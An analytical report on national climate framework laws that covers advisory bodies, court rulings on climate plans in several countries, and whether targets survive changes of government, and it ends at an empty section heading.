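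Governments have now adopted the committee's recommended level for all seven budgets, but have accepted fewer than a quarter of its yearly recommendations. An official told Dudley that setting the overall target was "a lot easier than agreeing to specific policies". Ministers and MPs both find it easy to approve distant budgets, whereas a rule about boilers annoys voters before the next election. Holder reports in *'We have to be realistic'* that, in one reply, the government insisted it could meet all its climate targets while rejecting measures that would "force families to make costly and burdensome changes".

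Whether advice concerns the future or the present only partly explains whether ministers follow it. Advice on carbon budgets is hard to compare with advice on current policy, because a budget is a single number and ministers must explain any departure from the advice on it. Distant budgets can also be contentious, as the Treasury's fight against the fourth one showed.

The government also adopted some present measures. One was electricity market reform, which power companies and investors supported. Another was bringing forward the ban on new petrol and diesel cars to the early 2030s, as the CCC had advised. A member of the committee's staff told Dudley that ministers agreed because carmakers were fairly supportive, and that the advice would have failed if the industry had been hostile. The ban was also about ten years away. Ministers seem to follow the adviser when the costs come later,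 or when the people who would bear them already accept the measure.

### Comparing advisers

Some of the LSE's interviewees accused New Zealand's Climate Change Commission of judging what was politically feasible, and the CCC faces the same temptation. CCC staff told Dudley that they met officials before publication, partly to learn what the government might accept, and considered rewording advice in response. Lord Deben, who chaired the CCC from 2012 to 2023, said he had been "very tough" about keeping it within its legal role so that it would not become political.

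This makes it hard to rank advisers by how often governments agree with them. A high rate could mean that the adviser is persuasive, or that it recommends only what ministers already intend to do. Evidence from outside the UK is also mostly testimony. WRI (2022) presents case studies of nine advisory bodies in six countries, based mainly on expert interviews, surveys and desk research. Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026) wrote in a conference abstract that evidence on the impact of such bodies "remains scarce".

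### The delivery gap

The delivery gap is the difference between a target and what adopted policies are likely to achieve. A country with a gap can still meet its target. The UK government's 2017 plan fell 6% short of the fourth carbon budget, which covers 2023 to 2027, but the Climate Change Committee now thinks it "highly likely" that the UK will meet that budget. The budget allows 1,950 million tonnes, and the UK used 1,124 million in the first three years. That leaves an average of 413 million for each of the last two, and emissions in 2025 were already 11% below that.

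Some of this came from events that were not part of any climate plan. Industry had the largest fall in emissions in 2025, mainly because the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks had closed, and high energy prices may have reduced heating. Parliament set the fourth and fifth budgets before the UK adopted its net-zero target, so meeting them no longer puts the country on course for net zero by 2050.

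The harder test is the UK's pledge under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030. In 2024 the CCC found credible plans for only a third of the necessary cuts, as the UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero* acknowledges. By June 2026 this had risen to 44%:

| The CCC's judgement, June 2026 | Share of cuts needed for 2030 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Credible plans | 44% | Renewable power, electric vehicles, heating in new homes |
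| Some risks | 15% | Lorries, peatland restoration |
| Significant risks | 19% | Heat pumps in existing homes beyond current grants, steelmaking at Scunthorpe |
| Insufficient plans | 4% | Heating in public buildings and low-income homes |
| No plan | 17% | – |

The UK emitted 407 million tonnes in 2025, including its share of international flights and shipping, and has to reach 291 million by 2030. The Climate Change Committee estimates that plans that are credible or carry only some risks would bring emissions down to 356 million. The gap to the target is 64 million tonnes after rounding, down from about 75 million a year earlier. If it kept shrinking by 11 million tonnes a year, it would still be about 20 million tonnes in 2030. The last three rows of the table add up to 40%, but 64 million tonnes is 55% of the cut still needed from the 2025 level, so the committee seems to measure its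 percentages from a higher baseline than current emissions.

Ministers published their current plan for the carbon budgets in October 2025, replacing one that the High Court had ruled unlawful. Emissions from road transport and buildings fall more slowly under the new plan than under the old one, and it misses the 2030 pledge, which the government still says it is committed to delivering. The plan does meet the sixth carbon budget, for 2033 to 2037, on paper, but it relies on a rapid expansion of engineered removals, which take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. These would supply 17% of the reductions between 2031 and 2037, and the Climate Change Committee says the plan lacks detail on how that will happen.

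Ministers produced a plan whose projected cuts meet the sixth budget but fall short of the 2030 pledge. The statute may explain the difference, because the budget is a legal duty under the Act and the pledge is not. The dates may also explain it, because officials can assume more technological progress by 2035 than by 2030. The duty to have a plan has not guaranteed one that the government's own adviser has confidence in. About two fifths of the cuts needed for the sixth budget depend on measures that the committee thinks carry significant risks or are insufficient.

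Heat pump installations are far below the level the government plans for 2030. Ministers want 450,000 a year by then, including about 250,000 in existing homes. Installers fitted about 52,000 in existing homes in 2025, only 7% more than the year before, after growth of 56% in 2024. The government has since closed a scheme that had paid for around a third of them.

The committee's main request in June 2026 was for a more ambitious plan to electrify heating, transport and industry. In November the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero published *The UK’s clean electrification roadmap* (2026), which sets out actions that ministers had already "legislated for, funded or in delivery". Meanwhile ministers were reviewing the zero-emission vehicle mandate, which requires carmakers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles. In a letter of 18 November, *Nigel Topping CMG to the Rt Hon Heidi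 Alexander MP*, the committee's chair warned the transport secretary against weakening the mandate and pointed out that sales of electric cars were growing faster than it required. Much of the 44% that the committee counts as credible depends on those sales.

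## Do courts enforce framework laws?

Courts can strike down climate plans that advisers can only criticise. They have twice rejected the UK's plan for its carbon budgets, forcing ministers to rewrite it, most recently in 2025. Averchenkova and Chan count 128 cases filed against governments by the end of 2024 over the ambition or implementation of climate targets and policies. Just over 40% of the decided cases of this type succeeded. That rate is a poor measure of how tightly the laws bind, because campaigners choose which cases to bring, and a win can mean anything from extra figures in a report to a new Act. The results depend heavily on the kind of duty the claimants invoked.

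### Duties to produce a plan

Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project challenged the UK's Net Zero Strategy of October 2021 under sections 13 and 14 of the Climate Change Act, which require the government to prepare policies for meeting the carbon budgets and report them to Parliament. Officials had estimated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth budget, but they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. In July 2022 the High Court held that without this information the minister could not properly decide, as section 13 requires, that the policies would be enough, and that Parliament should have had the figures too. The judge did not require the quantified policies to add up to 100%. He ordered a new report by the end of March 2023, and the government complied by publishing its Carbon Budget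 Delivery Plan on 30 March, as the law firm Pinsent Masons describes.

The same three groups sued again. The new plan had more detail, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court finds Government carbon reduction plan to be unlawful*, but the minister had approved it on the assumption that every policy would deliver in full. In May 2024 the High Court found this irrational. Ministers need enough advice to assess the risks and, where appropriate, quantify them, according to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Linklaters. The court gave the government 12 months to revise the plan, according to ESG Today's *UK High Court Rules Government's Climate Plan Unlawful*. After a change of government and an extended deadline, Labour published the replacement in October 2025.

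Both British rulings concerned what the minister knew. A minister who reads a frank account of the risks and still reasonably thinks the policies will work has probably met the duty, even if the adviser disagrees. British judges largely leave the choice of policy to the government, as a case about aviation shows. Two campaign groups challenged the government's aviation strategy because it contained no measures to limit flying directly. One of them also argued that the minister had misapplied section 13, but dropped the argument after a judge refused permission for it. In High Court (2025), Mrs Justice Lang noted that the claimants accepted that the elected government should decide the merits of the strategy.

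Irish judges examined the content of a plan more closely. Ireland's 2015 Act required the government to "specify the manner" in which it proposed to reach its objective for 2050. On 31 July 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed the 2017 plan, which Ireland's advisory council had found short on detail. The test was whether a reasonable and interested member of the public could tell from the plan how the government meant to reach the objective. The government had argued that this was a matter of policy, but the court answered that parliament had turned the policy into law by passing the Act. In 2021 parliament passed a much stronger law, with carbon budgets and a target of a 51% cut in emissions by 2030. The ruling doesn't fully explain this change, because the coalition that took office in June 2020 had already promised to strengthen the Act.

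The most demanding ruling on a climate plan came from Germany's Federal Administrative Court on 29 January 2026, in BVerwG's *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (2026). Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, had sued over the federal climate programme of October 2023. German law requires emissions to fall by at least 65% from 1990 levels by 2030. The government forecast that the country needed to save 1,100 million tonnes to meet that target and that the programme's measures would save 900 million. A lower court ordered the government in May 2024 to fill the gap, and the government appealed.

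The judges held that the climate act's 2030 target binds the federal government, and that the government's programme must contain every measure needed to reach it. They rejected the government's comparison of the act to a budget law, which permits spending but does not require it. Ministers could not rely on cuts by the states, companies or other EU countries to close the gap, but they kept wide freedom to choose measures and replace old ones with new.

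The appeal ended there because no higher administrative court exists, but the group ended up with less than it had won in 2024. The lower court had also ordered measures for individual sectors such as transport, but Parliament changed the sector rules while the appeal was pending, and both sides agreed that this part of the case was over.

The environment minister told the Bundestag the next day that the government had a clear responsibility and that he accepted it, according to the Bundesregierung's bulletin (2026). The government was already preparing a new programme for 2026, because the act requires one within a year of a new parliament. osna.fm's *DUH Threatens Court Enforcement Over 200‑Mt CO₂ Gap* reports that Deutsche Umwelthilfe threatened to enforce the judgment if the new programme left the gap open. That may be difficult, because the judges said that enforcement proceedings would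 not examine whether the forecasts in a revised programme were sound, and that anyone who doubted them would have to bring a new case.

New Zealand's High Court similarly ruled the government's emissions-reduction programme unlawful on 9 December 2026 because it did not give enough confidence that the cuts would happen (Agence France-Presse, in Kommersant's *Суд признал незаконным план Новой Зеландии по сокращению выбросов*, 2026). Two groups, Lawyers for Climate Action and the Environmental Law Initiative, had sued the climate minister in June 2025. They argued that the plan relied on a "high-risk, forestry-led approach" (Scoop, *Legal Experts Sue Climate Minister Over Glaring Holes In Emissions Plan*), and they also challenged changes ministers had made to an earlier plan in 2024. At the March 2026 hearing, the judge called the process behind those changes "as fundamentally flawed a process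 as I think I have ever seen" (Smellie, 2026, *Govt process to change climate plan 'fundamentally flawed', says judge*). The government can still appeal.

Claimants therefore won all five of these cases about plans. The true success rate is lower, because these cases are well known and unsuccessful ones attract less attention. But courts in four countries did find a national climate plan legally inadequate, over their governments' objections.

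### Duties on other public bodies

Ministers write the plans, but much of what cuts emissions needs approval from other bodies. Ireland's "consistent with" duty on public bodies, in section 15 of its Act, applies only "in so far as practicable". In August 2024 the planning commission refused permission for a 13-turbine wind farm in County Laois because it conflicted with the county's development plan. The developer, Coolglass, asked a court to quash the refusal and to declare that the commission was breaching section 15 by approving too few projects to meet the 2030 renewable energy target, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

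In January 2025 the High Court quashed the refusal, interpreting section 15 as requiring a public body to comply unless doing so was impracticable or impossible. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #1/2025* (2025) describes this standard as "only falling short of unconditional compliance". The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge highlights ABP’s climate-act obligations* (2025) explains that the judge, Richard Humphreys, relied on the strengthened wording.

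The Supreme Court upheld the result on 4 February 2026, but "on different and narrower grounds", according to Byrne Wallace Shields' *Supreme Court Clarifies Duties of Public Bodies Under National Climate Policy* (2026), an account by the commission's own lawyers. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that the Chief Justice, Donal O'Donnell, said section 15 creates an obligation that people can enforce by legal action if necessary. The obligation applies even to bodies that do not normally deal with climate change. But it is not absolute, and planners may still refuse a project that would help the climate, according to Pinsent Masons.

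After the ruling, Coolglass's wind farm application went back to the planning commission for a new decision. The Irish Times' *Wind farm developer Coolglass awarded 50% of legal costs* (2026) reports that the company recovered only half its costs because the judges had rejected several of its arguments. Most climate claimants are campaigners trying to make a government do more, but Coolglass was a company with money at stake, using a framework law against a public body that was blocking its project. If developers do this often, section 15 could affect what gets built more than rulings on national plans do.

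### Constitutional duties to protect people

In Germany and South Korea, claimants challenged the framework law itself, arguing that it did too little to protect their constitutional rights. The duty in both cases therefore came from the constitution, and the statute had to change.

Germany's 2019 climate act set yearly emissions limits up to 2030 and required a 55% cut by that year. For the period after 2030, it only required the government to set limits by ordinance in 2025. In a decision published in April 2021, the Constitutional Court held that this violated the freedoms of the young people who had complained, because they would later face drastic restrictions on almost everything they did if the country used up most of its remaining emissions budget before 2030. The judges left the 55% target in place but gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate the later period in more detail.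 They said parliament could not leave so important a matter to the executive without clearer instructions. This is one of the few cases in which a court has told a legislature that its framework statute was not detailed enough.

Parliament did more than the court required. An amended act, in force by the end of August 2021, required a 65% emissions cut by 2030 and climate neutrality by 2045 instead of 2050. A federal election was due that September and the Greens were polling strongly, which gave the parties another reason to hurry. The 65% target later became the basis for the 2026 judgment, so the 2021 ruling had effects beyond its own order.

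South Korea's law had a similar gap, with a target for 2030 but none for 2031 to 2049. On 29 August 2024 the Constitutional Court held that this failed the state's duty to protect its people, and gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to fix it. The court rejected the complaint that the 2030 target, a 40% cut from 2018 levels, was too low. A challenge to the yearly path towards that target also failed, because only five of the nine judges supported it and a finding of unconstitutionality needs six. In November 2025 the government announced a cut of 53–61% by 2035. This pledge covers one of the 19 missing years, whereas the court had asked for a path set in law up to 2049.

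Both courts were concerned with how the burden was spread over time, but refused to choose a stricter figure for 2030. They ordered new legislation and left the size of the cuts to legislators.

### Where judges declined

The clearest failure was in Canada. In 2007 opposition parties passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act over the objections of a Conservative minority government. The act required the minister to prepare a yearly plan with measures "to ensure that Canada meets its obligations" under the protocol, which meant cutting average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 6% below 1990 levels. It also required the cabinet to make the necessary regulations. The government openly stated in its plan that Canada would not meet the target, and Friends of the Earth went to court.

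In October 2008 the Federal Court held that it could not enforce these duties. The plan had to take account of matters such as a fair transition for workers, which the judge saw as policy questions that a court had no standard for deciding. He also took the Act's provisions for reports and outside reviews as a sign that parliament had meant to hold the government to account itself. He thought a court might step in if a minister produced no plan at all, but could not assess a plan's contents. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in 2009, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in 2010. Canada gave notice in December 2011 that it was leaving the protocol, and parliament repealed the Act in June 2012.

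Another court might well have decided the Canadian case differently. The Canadian plan had a larger gap than the German one, and the government admitted it. An Irish court would probably have found that the plan did not specify how Canada would reach its target. Canadian courts may also have become less deferential since then. In a later case, Ontario argued that its climate target was meaningless and that it did not have to comply with it, and National Magazine reports that two courts rejected this argument. But that claim was constitutional, so it does not settle how a court would now treat a statute like the 2007 Act.

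Judges have also refused to rewrite the advice of an independent body. In 2021 Lawyers for Climate Action sued New Zealand's Climate Change Commission, arguing that its advice on the first three emissions budgets was too weak. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2025), the group read the law as making consistency with limiting global warming to 1.5°C a "bottom-line requirement". The High Court found for the commission on every ground, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the group's appeal. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in December 2025, according to the Climate Change Commission's *Judicial Review* (2025), which ended the case. A year later the same group won a case against the minister by challenging whether his plan would deliver the budgets, rather than whether the budgets were ambitious enough.

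Framework laws have given claimants almost no help against companies. The German judges noted that the climate act generally has no direct legal effect on private parties, and White & Case, a law firm, reports that the country's Federal Court of Justice has rejected a request for an injunction against two carmakers. Claims had looked more promising in New Zealand, where the Supreme Court in 2024 allowed a claim for climate damage against Fonterra and other large emitters to go to trial under the general law on civil wrongs. But on 24 August 2026 a new Act ruled out civil liability for harm caused by contributing to climate change. *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law* (Bookman, 2026) describes it as the first national law to do so comprehensively. Parliaments can change the law when they dislike where a case is heading, as Germany's did with its sector rules.

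None of these courts ordered a government to cut emissions by a set amount. The closest is the German judgment of 2026, which found the programme unlawful because of the missing 200 million tonnes. But the government can comply with a document that forecasts a 65% cut, whatever then happens to emissions. The best-known order to cut by a set amount was upheld in 2019 by the Dutch Supreme Court, and required a cut of at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. That case, brought by the Urgenda foundation, rested on human rights and not on a framework law.

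The rulings are mostly about plans because campaigners who want a useful remedy sue over the plan. By the time anyone can tell whether a government has met an outcome duty, it is too late for a judge to do much about it. A duty to plan falls due years earlier. New Zealand's Act reflects this limit by allowing courts only to declare that a budget has been missed.

### Which wording made duties enforceable

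The table compares the words that courts had to interpret.

| Law | Wording | How the courts treated it |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 13 | Policies the minister "considers will enable" the budgets to be met | Checked the minister's information and reasoning |
| Ireland, section 4 (2015) | A plan must "specify the manner" of reaching the objective | Quashed a vague plan |
| Ireland, section 15 (2021) | Act "consistent with" climate plans "in so far as practicable" | Binding, with some room to refuse |
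| Germany, sections 3 and 9 | Emissions "are reduced" by at least 65%, and the programme sets out what the government "will" do | Required measures that add up to the target |
| New Zealand, section 5ZN | Public bodies may consider targets "if they think fit" | Usually optional |
| Canada (2007) | Measures "to ensure" that Canada meets its Kyoto obligations | Left to parliament |

Courts enforced the UK's duty but not Canada's, even though Canada's "ensure" sounds stricter than the UK's "considers". The British judges had to decide only whether a minister had enough information to reach a decision, a kind of question they were used to answering. The Canadian judge thought he was being asked to run climate policy.

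The German wording did the most to make the target enforceable because the statute set a number and required a programme of measures to reach it. A judge could compare the programme's projected cuts with the target without deciding whether a speed limit is better than a subsidy for heat pumps. The UK target is just as precise, but the word "considers" makes the duty depend on the minister's opinion of whether the plan will meet it, so a plan with a projected shortfall is not automatically unlawful.

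Weak wording can still gain some legal force. According to a case summary, Lawyers for Climate Action NZ's *Supreme Court*, New Zealand's highest court has said that considering the targets may become mandatory under section 5ZN, depending on the decision. The case concerned tenders for oil and gas exploration, where the effect on the climate was hard to overlook, so it is not safe to assume the same for a decision about a local road.

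Conditions and complexity can make a legal duty ineffective before it reaches a court. ClientEarth, one of the groups that sued the UK government, compared six framework laws in *Navigating Net-Zero* (2021). It found that Mexico's targets were not legally binding because they depended on international support. French lawyers told its researchers that their country's law, with more than 150 implementing regulations, was so unwieldy that in practice it hardly bound anyone.

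Enforcing a duty in court also requires somebody who is entitled to sue. Germany's climate act expressly creates no rights that individuals can enforce in court. Deutsche Umwelthilfe could sue because another statute lets recognised environmental groups challenge certain plans, and because the judges thought EU law and the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters, required them to read that right broadly. In a country outside the EU with no such rule for campaign groups, the same act might have been unenforceable. Drafters who copy only its target and planning duty may leave out the right to sue that made it enforceable in Germany.

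### Do rulings change policy or only documents?

The British evidence is discouraging. In June 2023, three months after ministers published the first court-ordered plan, the Climate Change Committee said it was markedly less confident than a year earlier that the UK would meet its targets. That September Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035. The second replacement plan is slower in some sectors than the one the court had rejected, though its account of the risks is probably more honest, as the judges had asked. In 2026 the committee found credible plans for a larger share of the 2030 cuts than it had in 2024, but a new government with different policies had taken office in between.

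Germany's 2021 ruling has the best claim to have changed something other than a report, because it quickly led to stricter legal targets. But the change was to the targets themselves, and the 2023 programme fell 200 million tonnes short of them.

A proper test would compare the plans before and after each ruling, measure by measure. Researchers would count only emissions savings from new taxes, bans, standards or spending, not from revised forecasts. This matters for Germany, where the judges expressly allowed the government to update its forecasts. A weak economy lowers expected emissions and could close part of the gap without any new measures. Researchers would also check two years later whether the new measures were in force.

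They would also need a comparison with governments that faced no ruling or narrowly won, because elections and energy prices change policy too. Cabinet papers and interviews could show whether ministers adopted a measure because of the court. Such a study might still miss some of the effect, because a government may improve a plan to avoid a case that nobody then brings. Fankhauser and colleagues heard that the threat of judicial review alarmed British civil servants.

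The effect of the Coolglass judgment in Ireland is simpler to check. If the judgment matters, the planning commission should approve a larger share of wind farms than it did before, or at least explain its refusals differently and have fewer of them overturned in court.

New Zealand will be a good test of how a government responds to losing in court. The day before the ruling against the minister, the government released projections that emissions would exceed the 2031 to 2035 budget by 12.5 million tonnes, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand projected to miss 2050 net-zero climate target* (2026). Methane, mostly from farming, was on course to fall by 5% by 2030, half the targeted cut. Ministers could respond by adding measures for farms and transport, by reissuing the same plan with better arguments, or by asking parliament to change the Act. They had already persuaded parliament to lower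 the methane target for 2050.

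## Do framework laws survive a change of government?

A government that opposes a framework law, or loses a court case under it, can ask parliament to change it. Canada repealed its Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in 2012. Elsewhere, governments have more often kept the statute and removed the provisions they objected to.

### Britain's vote, then and now

The whole law is most obviously at risk in the UK. On 28 October 2008 the Commons passed the climate change bill at its final reading by 463 votes to 3, according to Power Magazine's *UK ministers OK legally binding targets in climate change bill* (2008). The usual figure of five opponents includes tellers, the MPs who count the votes, according to The Ecologist's *Why Lilley voted against climate action*. On 24 June 2026 the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 332 to 94, according to Argus Media's *UK to set in law GHG cuts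 of 87pc over 1990-2042* (2026). The share voting against had risen from under 1% to 22%.

The change among Conservatives was larger than those totals suggest. Carbon Brief counts 131 who supported the Act in 2008. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows 85 Conservatives and six Reform UK MPs voting against the budget, and no Conservative voting for it. Its party breakdown adds up to a few votes fewer than the official result. One of the 85 was Claire Coutinho, who as energy secretary in 2024 wrote of her government's "unwavering commitment" to its emissions targets.

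The day before, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret to its approval of the budget, as UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records. The statement did not block the order. The only Conservative peer to vote against it was Lord Deben, the CCC's former chair.

The consensus of 2008 was shallower than the final vote suggests. The bill passed its second reading that June by 344 to 3, but the Labour MP Colin Challen complained in a motion on the UK Parliament website that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted in favour. ConservativeHome (2008) reported that the party's leaders had issued only a one-line whip, the mildest instruction to attend, because they feared a rebellion. Many of the doubters had stayed away. The comparison with 2026 is also inexact, since the 2008 vote created the system and the 2026 vote set a single budget within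 it. But MPs approved the previous budget in 2021 without a vote count, so the open split is recent.

Labour held 403 of the 650 seats in June 2026, so the vote shows only that a government in favour of carbon budgets could still pass one. The harder test will come if a party that opposes the Act wins the next election, which is due by August 2029. Sir Christopher Chope, one of the five MPs who opposed the Act in 2008, has already introduced a bill to repeal it, the *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026), but bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

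### What repeal would and would not undo

Repeal would need a new Act, passed by both Houses. It would remove the 2050 target, the carbon budgets up to 2042, the CCC and the planning duties that campaigners have used in court.

Repealing the Climate Change Act 2008 would also affect some rules for firms. The Act lets ministers set up trading schemes, and they have used this power to create both the UK's emissions trading scheme and the zero-emission vehicle mandate, which in law is a scheme for trading allowances between carmakers. A repeal bill would have to preserve these schemes, replace them or let them end. The fines for boiler manufacturers, the Conservatives' main example of what the Act forces on people, rest on the Energy Act 2023, so they would remain until ministers revoked them separately.

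Repeal would also leave other parts of climate policy in place, and it would not reopen the coal plants. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* lists company climate reporting and financial incentives for low-carbon energy as tools alongside the Act. Carbon Brief points out that the trade agreement with the EU reaffirms each side's ambition of climate neutrality by 2050 and contains rules against weakening climate protection.

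The threat of repeal may already be raising the cost of energy investment. Rutter argues in *Badenoch's breaking of the climate consensus will have consequences*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, that energy companies had benefited from knowing that a change of government would not mean a radical change of direction. If they expect a reversal in 2029, they will want a higher return before they invest. A commentary from Oxford's Smith School makes the same prediction but says the effect on investors' risk premiums is "still small". Neither gives a figure. If they are right, a law meant to make promises credible can lose some of its value while still fully in force.

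### Germany: the trigger that named a ministry

Germany's 2019 climate act required a ministry to present an emergency programme if its sector exceeded its yearly emissions limit. Bierl explains in the newspaper Jungle World that the ministry had three months to do so after the Council of Experts on Climate Change checked the previous year's figures. The council examined the assumptions behind the proposed measures, and the full cabinet then had to adopt a programme that would bring the sector back within its limits. Because the requirement depended on the previous year's measured emissions, a ministry could not avoid triggering it with an optimistic forecast.

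Transport exceeded its limit by 2 million tonnes in 2021 and 9 million in 2022, according to government figures in a Bundestag paper. The ministry, then run by the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), presented proposals in July 2022. *Court ruling requires German govt to present climate action programmes* (Kyllmann, 2023) reports that the council judged them insufficient to meet future targets. The government then folded transport and buildings into its general climate programme of 2023, which a court later found to be 200 million tonnes short.

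Two environmental groups, Deutsche Umwelthilfe and BUND, sued. On 30 November 2023 the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg held that the general programme could not replace an emergency one. It ordered measures that would keep both sectors within their limits in every year from 2024 to 2030. The court allowed an appeal, and parliament changed the law before the government had to comply.

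The Bundestag passed the amendment on 26 April 2024. It replaced the separate yearly limits for each sector with a single total for all sectors over several years. The government as a whole is now responsible for meeting that total, and each ministry owes only an "appropriate contribution" (generationengerechtigkeit.info, 2025). The government has to act only after an overshoot in two consecutive years, according to Marczinzik's municipal summary, *Zusammenfassung des Klimaschutzberichts 2024 der Bundesregierung*. The national targets stayed the same. Two years of overshoots in transport probably prompted the change. The court ruling did not, because ministers had proposed the change five months earlier, in June 2023.

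A briefing for Green MPs, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2024), assured them that the amended act allowed not a gram more CO2 than the old one and that every sector kept its own target. *Kurzbriefing zur KSG-Novelle* (2024), by the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, said the sector targets now had the status of friendly recommendations. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second matters more for enforcement, because a ministry can now exceed its target for years without consequence as long as the national total looks safe.

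The FDP had a respectable argument about cost. In *Klimaschutz wird schnell, effizient und kostengünstig* (2024), the party objected that the old limits applied even where another sector could make the same cuts more cheaply. A tonne of emissions has the same effect on the climate whichever sector it comes from. But Germany also has an EU limit on emissions outside the trading system, including most of those from transport and heating, and surplus cuts at power stations do not help to meet it.

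The trigger failed on its own terms because it never produced an adequate transport programme. Flachsland, Edenhofer and Zwar (2024), in *Not a Disaster, but a Missed Opportunity*, argue that many critics of the amendment had overestimated how well emergency programmes could enforce the targets. But the trigger made the failure public. Under an ordinary strategy, the ministry could have missed its target quietly. Instead, an official body published the overshoot and judged the remedy, a court found the government in breach, and the coalition had to hold a vote to remove the rule.

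It is less clear whether that publicity hurt anyone. The FDP advertised the reversal as a victory, although defenders of framework laws assume that a public reversal embarrasses the government. The party's deputy parliamentary leader, Lukas Köhler, said that ending the yearly sector targets ensured there would be no driving bans, and that a review in 2028 would consider whether the rest of the act's rules could go too. A party whose voters dislike the law can campaign on having voted to weaken it.

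### Scotland: a target set higher than the advice

Scotland has its own climate act, and in 2019 its parliament required emissions in 2030 to be 75% below 1990 levels. The CCC, which also advises the Scottish government, had recommended 70%. Opposition members pushed for the higher figure, and the governing Scottish National Party accepted it. The law also set annual targets, and Scotland missed eight of the first twelve.

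In March 2024 the CCC said the pace needed to reach Scotland's 2030 target of a 75% cut in emissions was beyond what was credible. The following month the Scottish government announced it would drop that target and the yearly ones. That November the Scottish Parliament replaced them with five-year carbon budgets on the British model, and kept the goal of net zero by 2045.

The ministers who abandoned the target did so without a change of government, because 2030 was close enough for them to see that they would miss it. Their party had been in office since 2007 and had voted for the target.

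The 75% target failed as a way to cut emissions, perhaps inevitably, because Parliament had set it above its adviser's figure without a plan for reaching it. But the statute made the retreat politically damaging. Anger among members of the Scottish Greens, who were sharing power with the SNP, put the two parties' agreement in doubt. The first minister, Humza Yousaf, ended it a week after the announcement and resigned a few days later. Other disputes contributed, including one over health care for transgender children, so the climate target was only partly responsible. Still, revising a figure in a government strategy would probably not have caused a crisis of that size, because ministers could have done it without asking anyone.

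### New Zealand: the methane target and the adviser

Of the three countries, New Zealand had the clearest change of government. Its 2019 law, passed under Labour, required methane from farming and waste to fall by 10% from 2017 levels by 2030 and by 24–47% by 2050. The National Party voted for the law but objected to the 2050 range. It returned to office in late 2023, leading a coalition.

The coalition asked a panel of scientists how large a cut would keep methane from adding any further warming. Methane breaks down in the air within about a decade, so a steady herd of cattle causes roughly steady warming, and a modest cut is enough to stop that warming from growing. The panel's answer was 14–24% by 2050. The Climate Change Commission had recommended a tighter target of 35–47%. The panel's range would leave in place the warming that existing herds already cause, which the commission wanted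 to reduce.

In October 2025 the government chose 14–24% and ruled out a tax on farm methane. Parliament amended the Act before the end of the year. In November ministers announced that the commission would no longer advise on the plans for meeting emissions budgets, which had been one of its main tasks. The Act that barred civil claims against large emitters followed in August 2026.

Unlike a strategy, the law forced the government to put its choice beside the commission's published advice and to win a vote. The coalition had a majority, so it won easily. The change to the commission's role may matter more in the long run than the lower target, because anyone who reads the Act can see the target, while a weak plan is harder to spot when the commission advises on less.

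### Do provisions go once they begin to bite?

The German and Scottish cases suggest that parliaments keep framework laws but remove any part once it forces a hard decision. The other cases fit this pattern less well.

| Provision | Had it begun to bite? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's sector trigger | Yes, after two overshoots and a court order | Removed in 2024 |
| Scotland's 75% target for 2030 | Yes, six years away with no credible route | Removed in 2024 |
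| New Zealand's methane target for 2050 | Hardly, with no price on farm emissions | Lowered in 2025 |
| Canada's Kyoto act | No, the courts would not enforce it | Repealed in 2012 |
| UK's fourth carbon budget | Yes, the Treasury fought it in 2011 | Confirmed in 2014 |
| UK's duty to plan for the budgets | Yes, after two defeats in court | Still in force |
| Germany's 65% target for 2030 | Yes, after the ruling of January 2026 | Still in force |

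Two of the five provisions that had begun to have a practical effect are gone. Two further provisions had little practical effect, and governments that had disliked them from the start weakened both. New Zealand lowered its long-term methane target but kept its 2030 target, which it is on course to miss.

The provisions that survived seem to be those a government could satisfy with a document, unlike the German trigger and the Scottish target. British ministers could answer their defeats in court with a better plan, as the German government can after the 2026 ruling. The German transport ministry needed either lower emissions or a programme that convinced the council, and Scotland could not meet its 75% target with a plan alone. If this is right, the provisions most likely to survive are those that ministers can meet on paper, which is discouraging for anyone who wants lower emissions. Seven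 cases that happen to be well documented cannot prove this, and the two German and British provisions that survived may yet be removed.

Laws that parliaments tightened show a similar pattern. The UK raised its 2050 target to net zero in 2019. Public attention was high when Denmark in 2020, and Ireland and Germany in 2021, passed acts setting much tougher targets for 2030, about a decade ahead. Scotland's 75% target dates from the same period. The UK tightened its rules again on the day it approved the seventh carbon budget. According to the minister's speech in Westminster Brief, ministers can no longer use foreign carbon credits to meet the fifth budget, and international flights and shipping formally count from the sixth. The CCC already thought the country was on track for the fifth budget, so giving up the credits made little difference.

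In 2021 Germany's parliament tightened the targets in its climate act, but in 2024 it removed the mechanism that required a particular minister to act on them. The second change mattered more, although the coalition treated it as a technical reform and the first as progress.

The costly parts may be so exposed partly because few climate institutions help the people who bear the costs. Ariadne's *Mapping variation in institutions for climate policymaking*, a German research report based on 22 interviews about Germany, the UK, Sweden and Australia, found that laws and advisory bodies mostly supply information and keep climate policy on the agenda, and that few of them compensate losers. That fits Lockwood's argument that a law lasts when enough people have a stake in it. German drivers who feared weekend driving bans, for example, had no stake in the sector limits.

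### What would show that legal form slows backsliding

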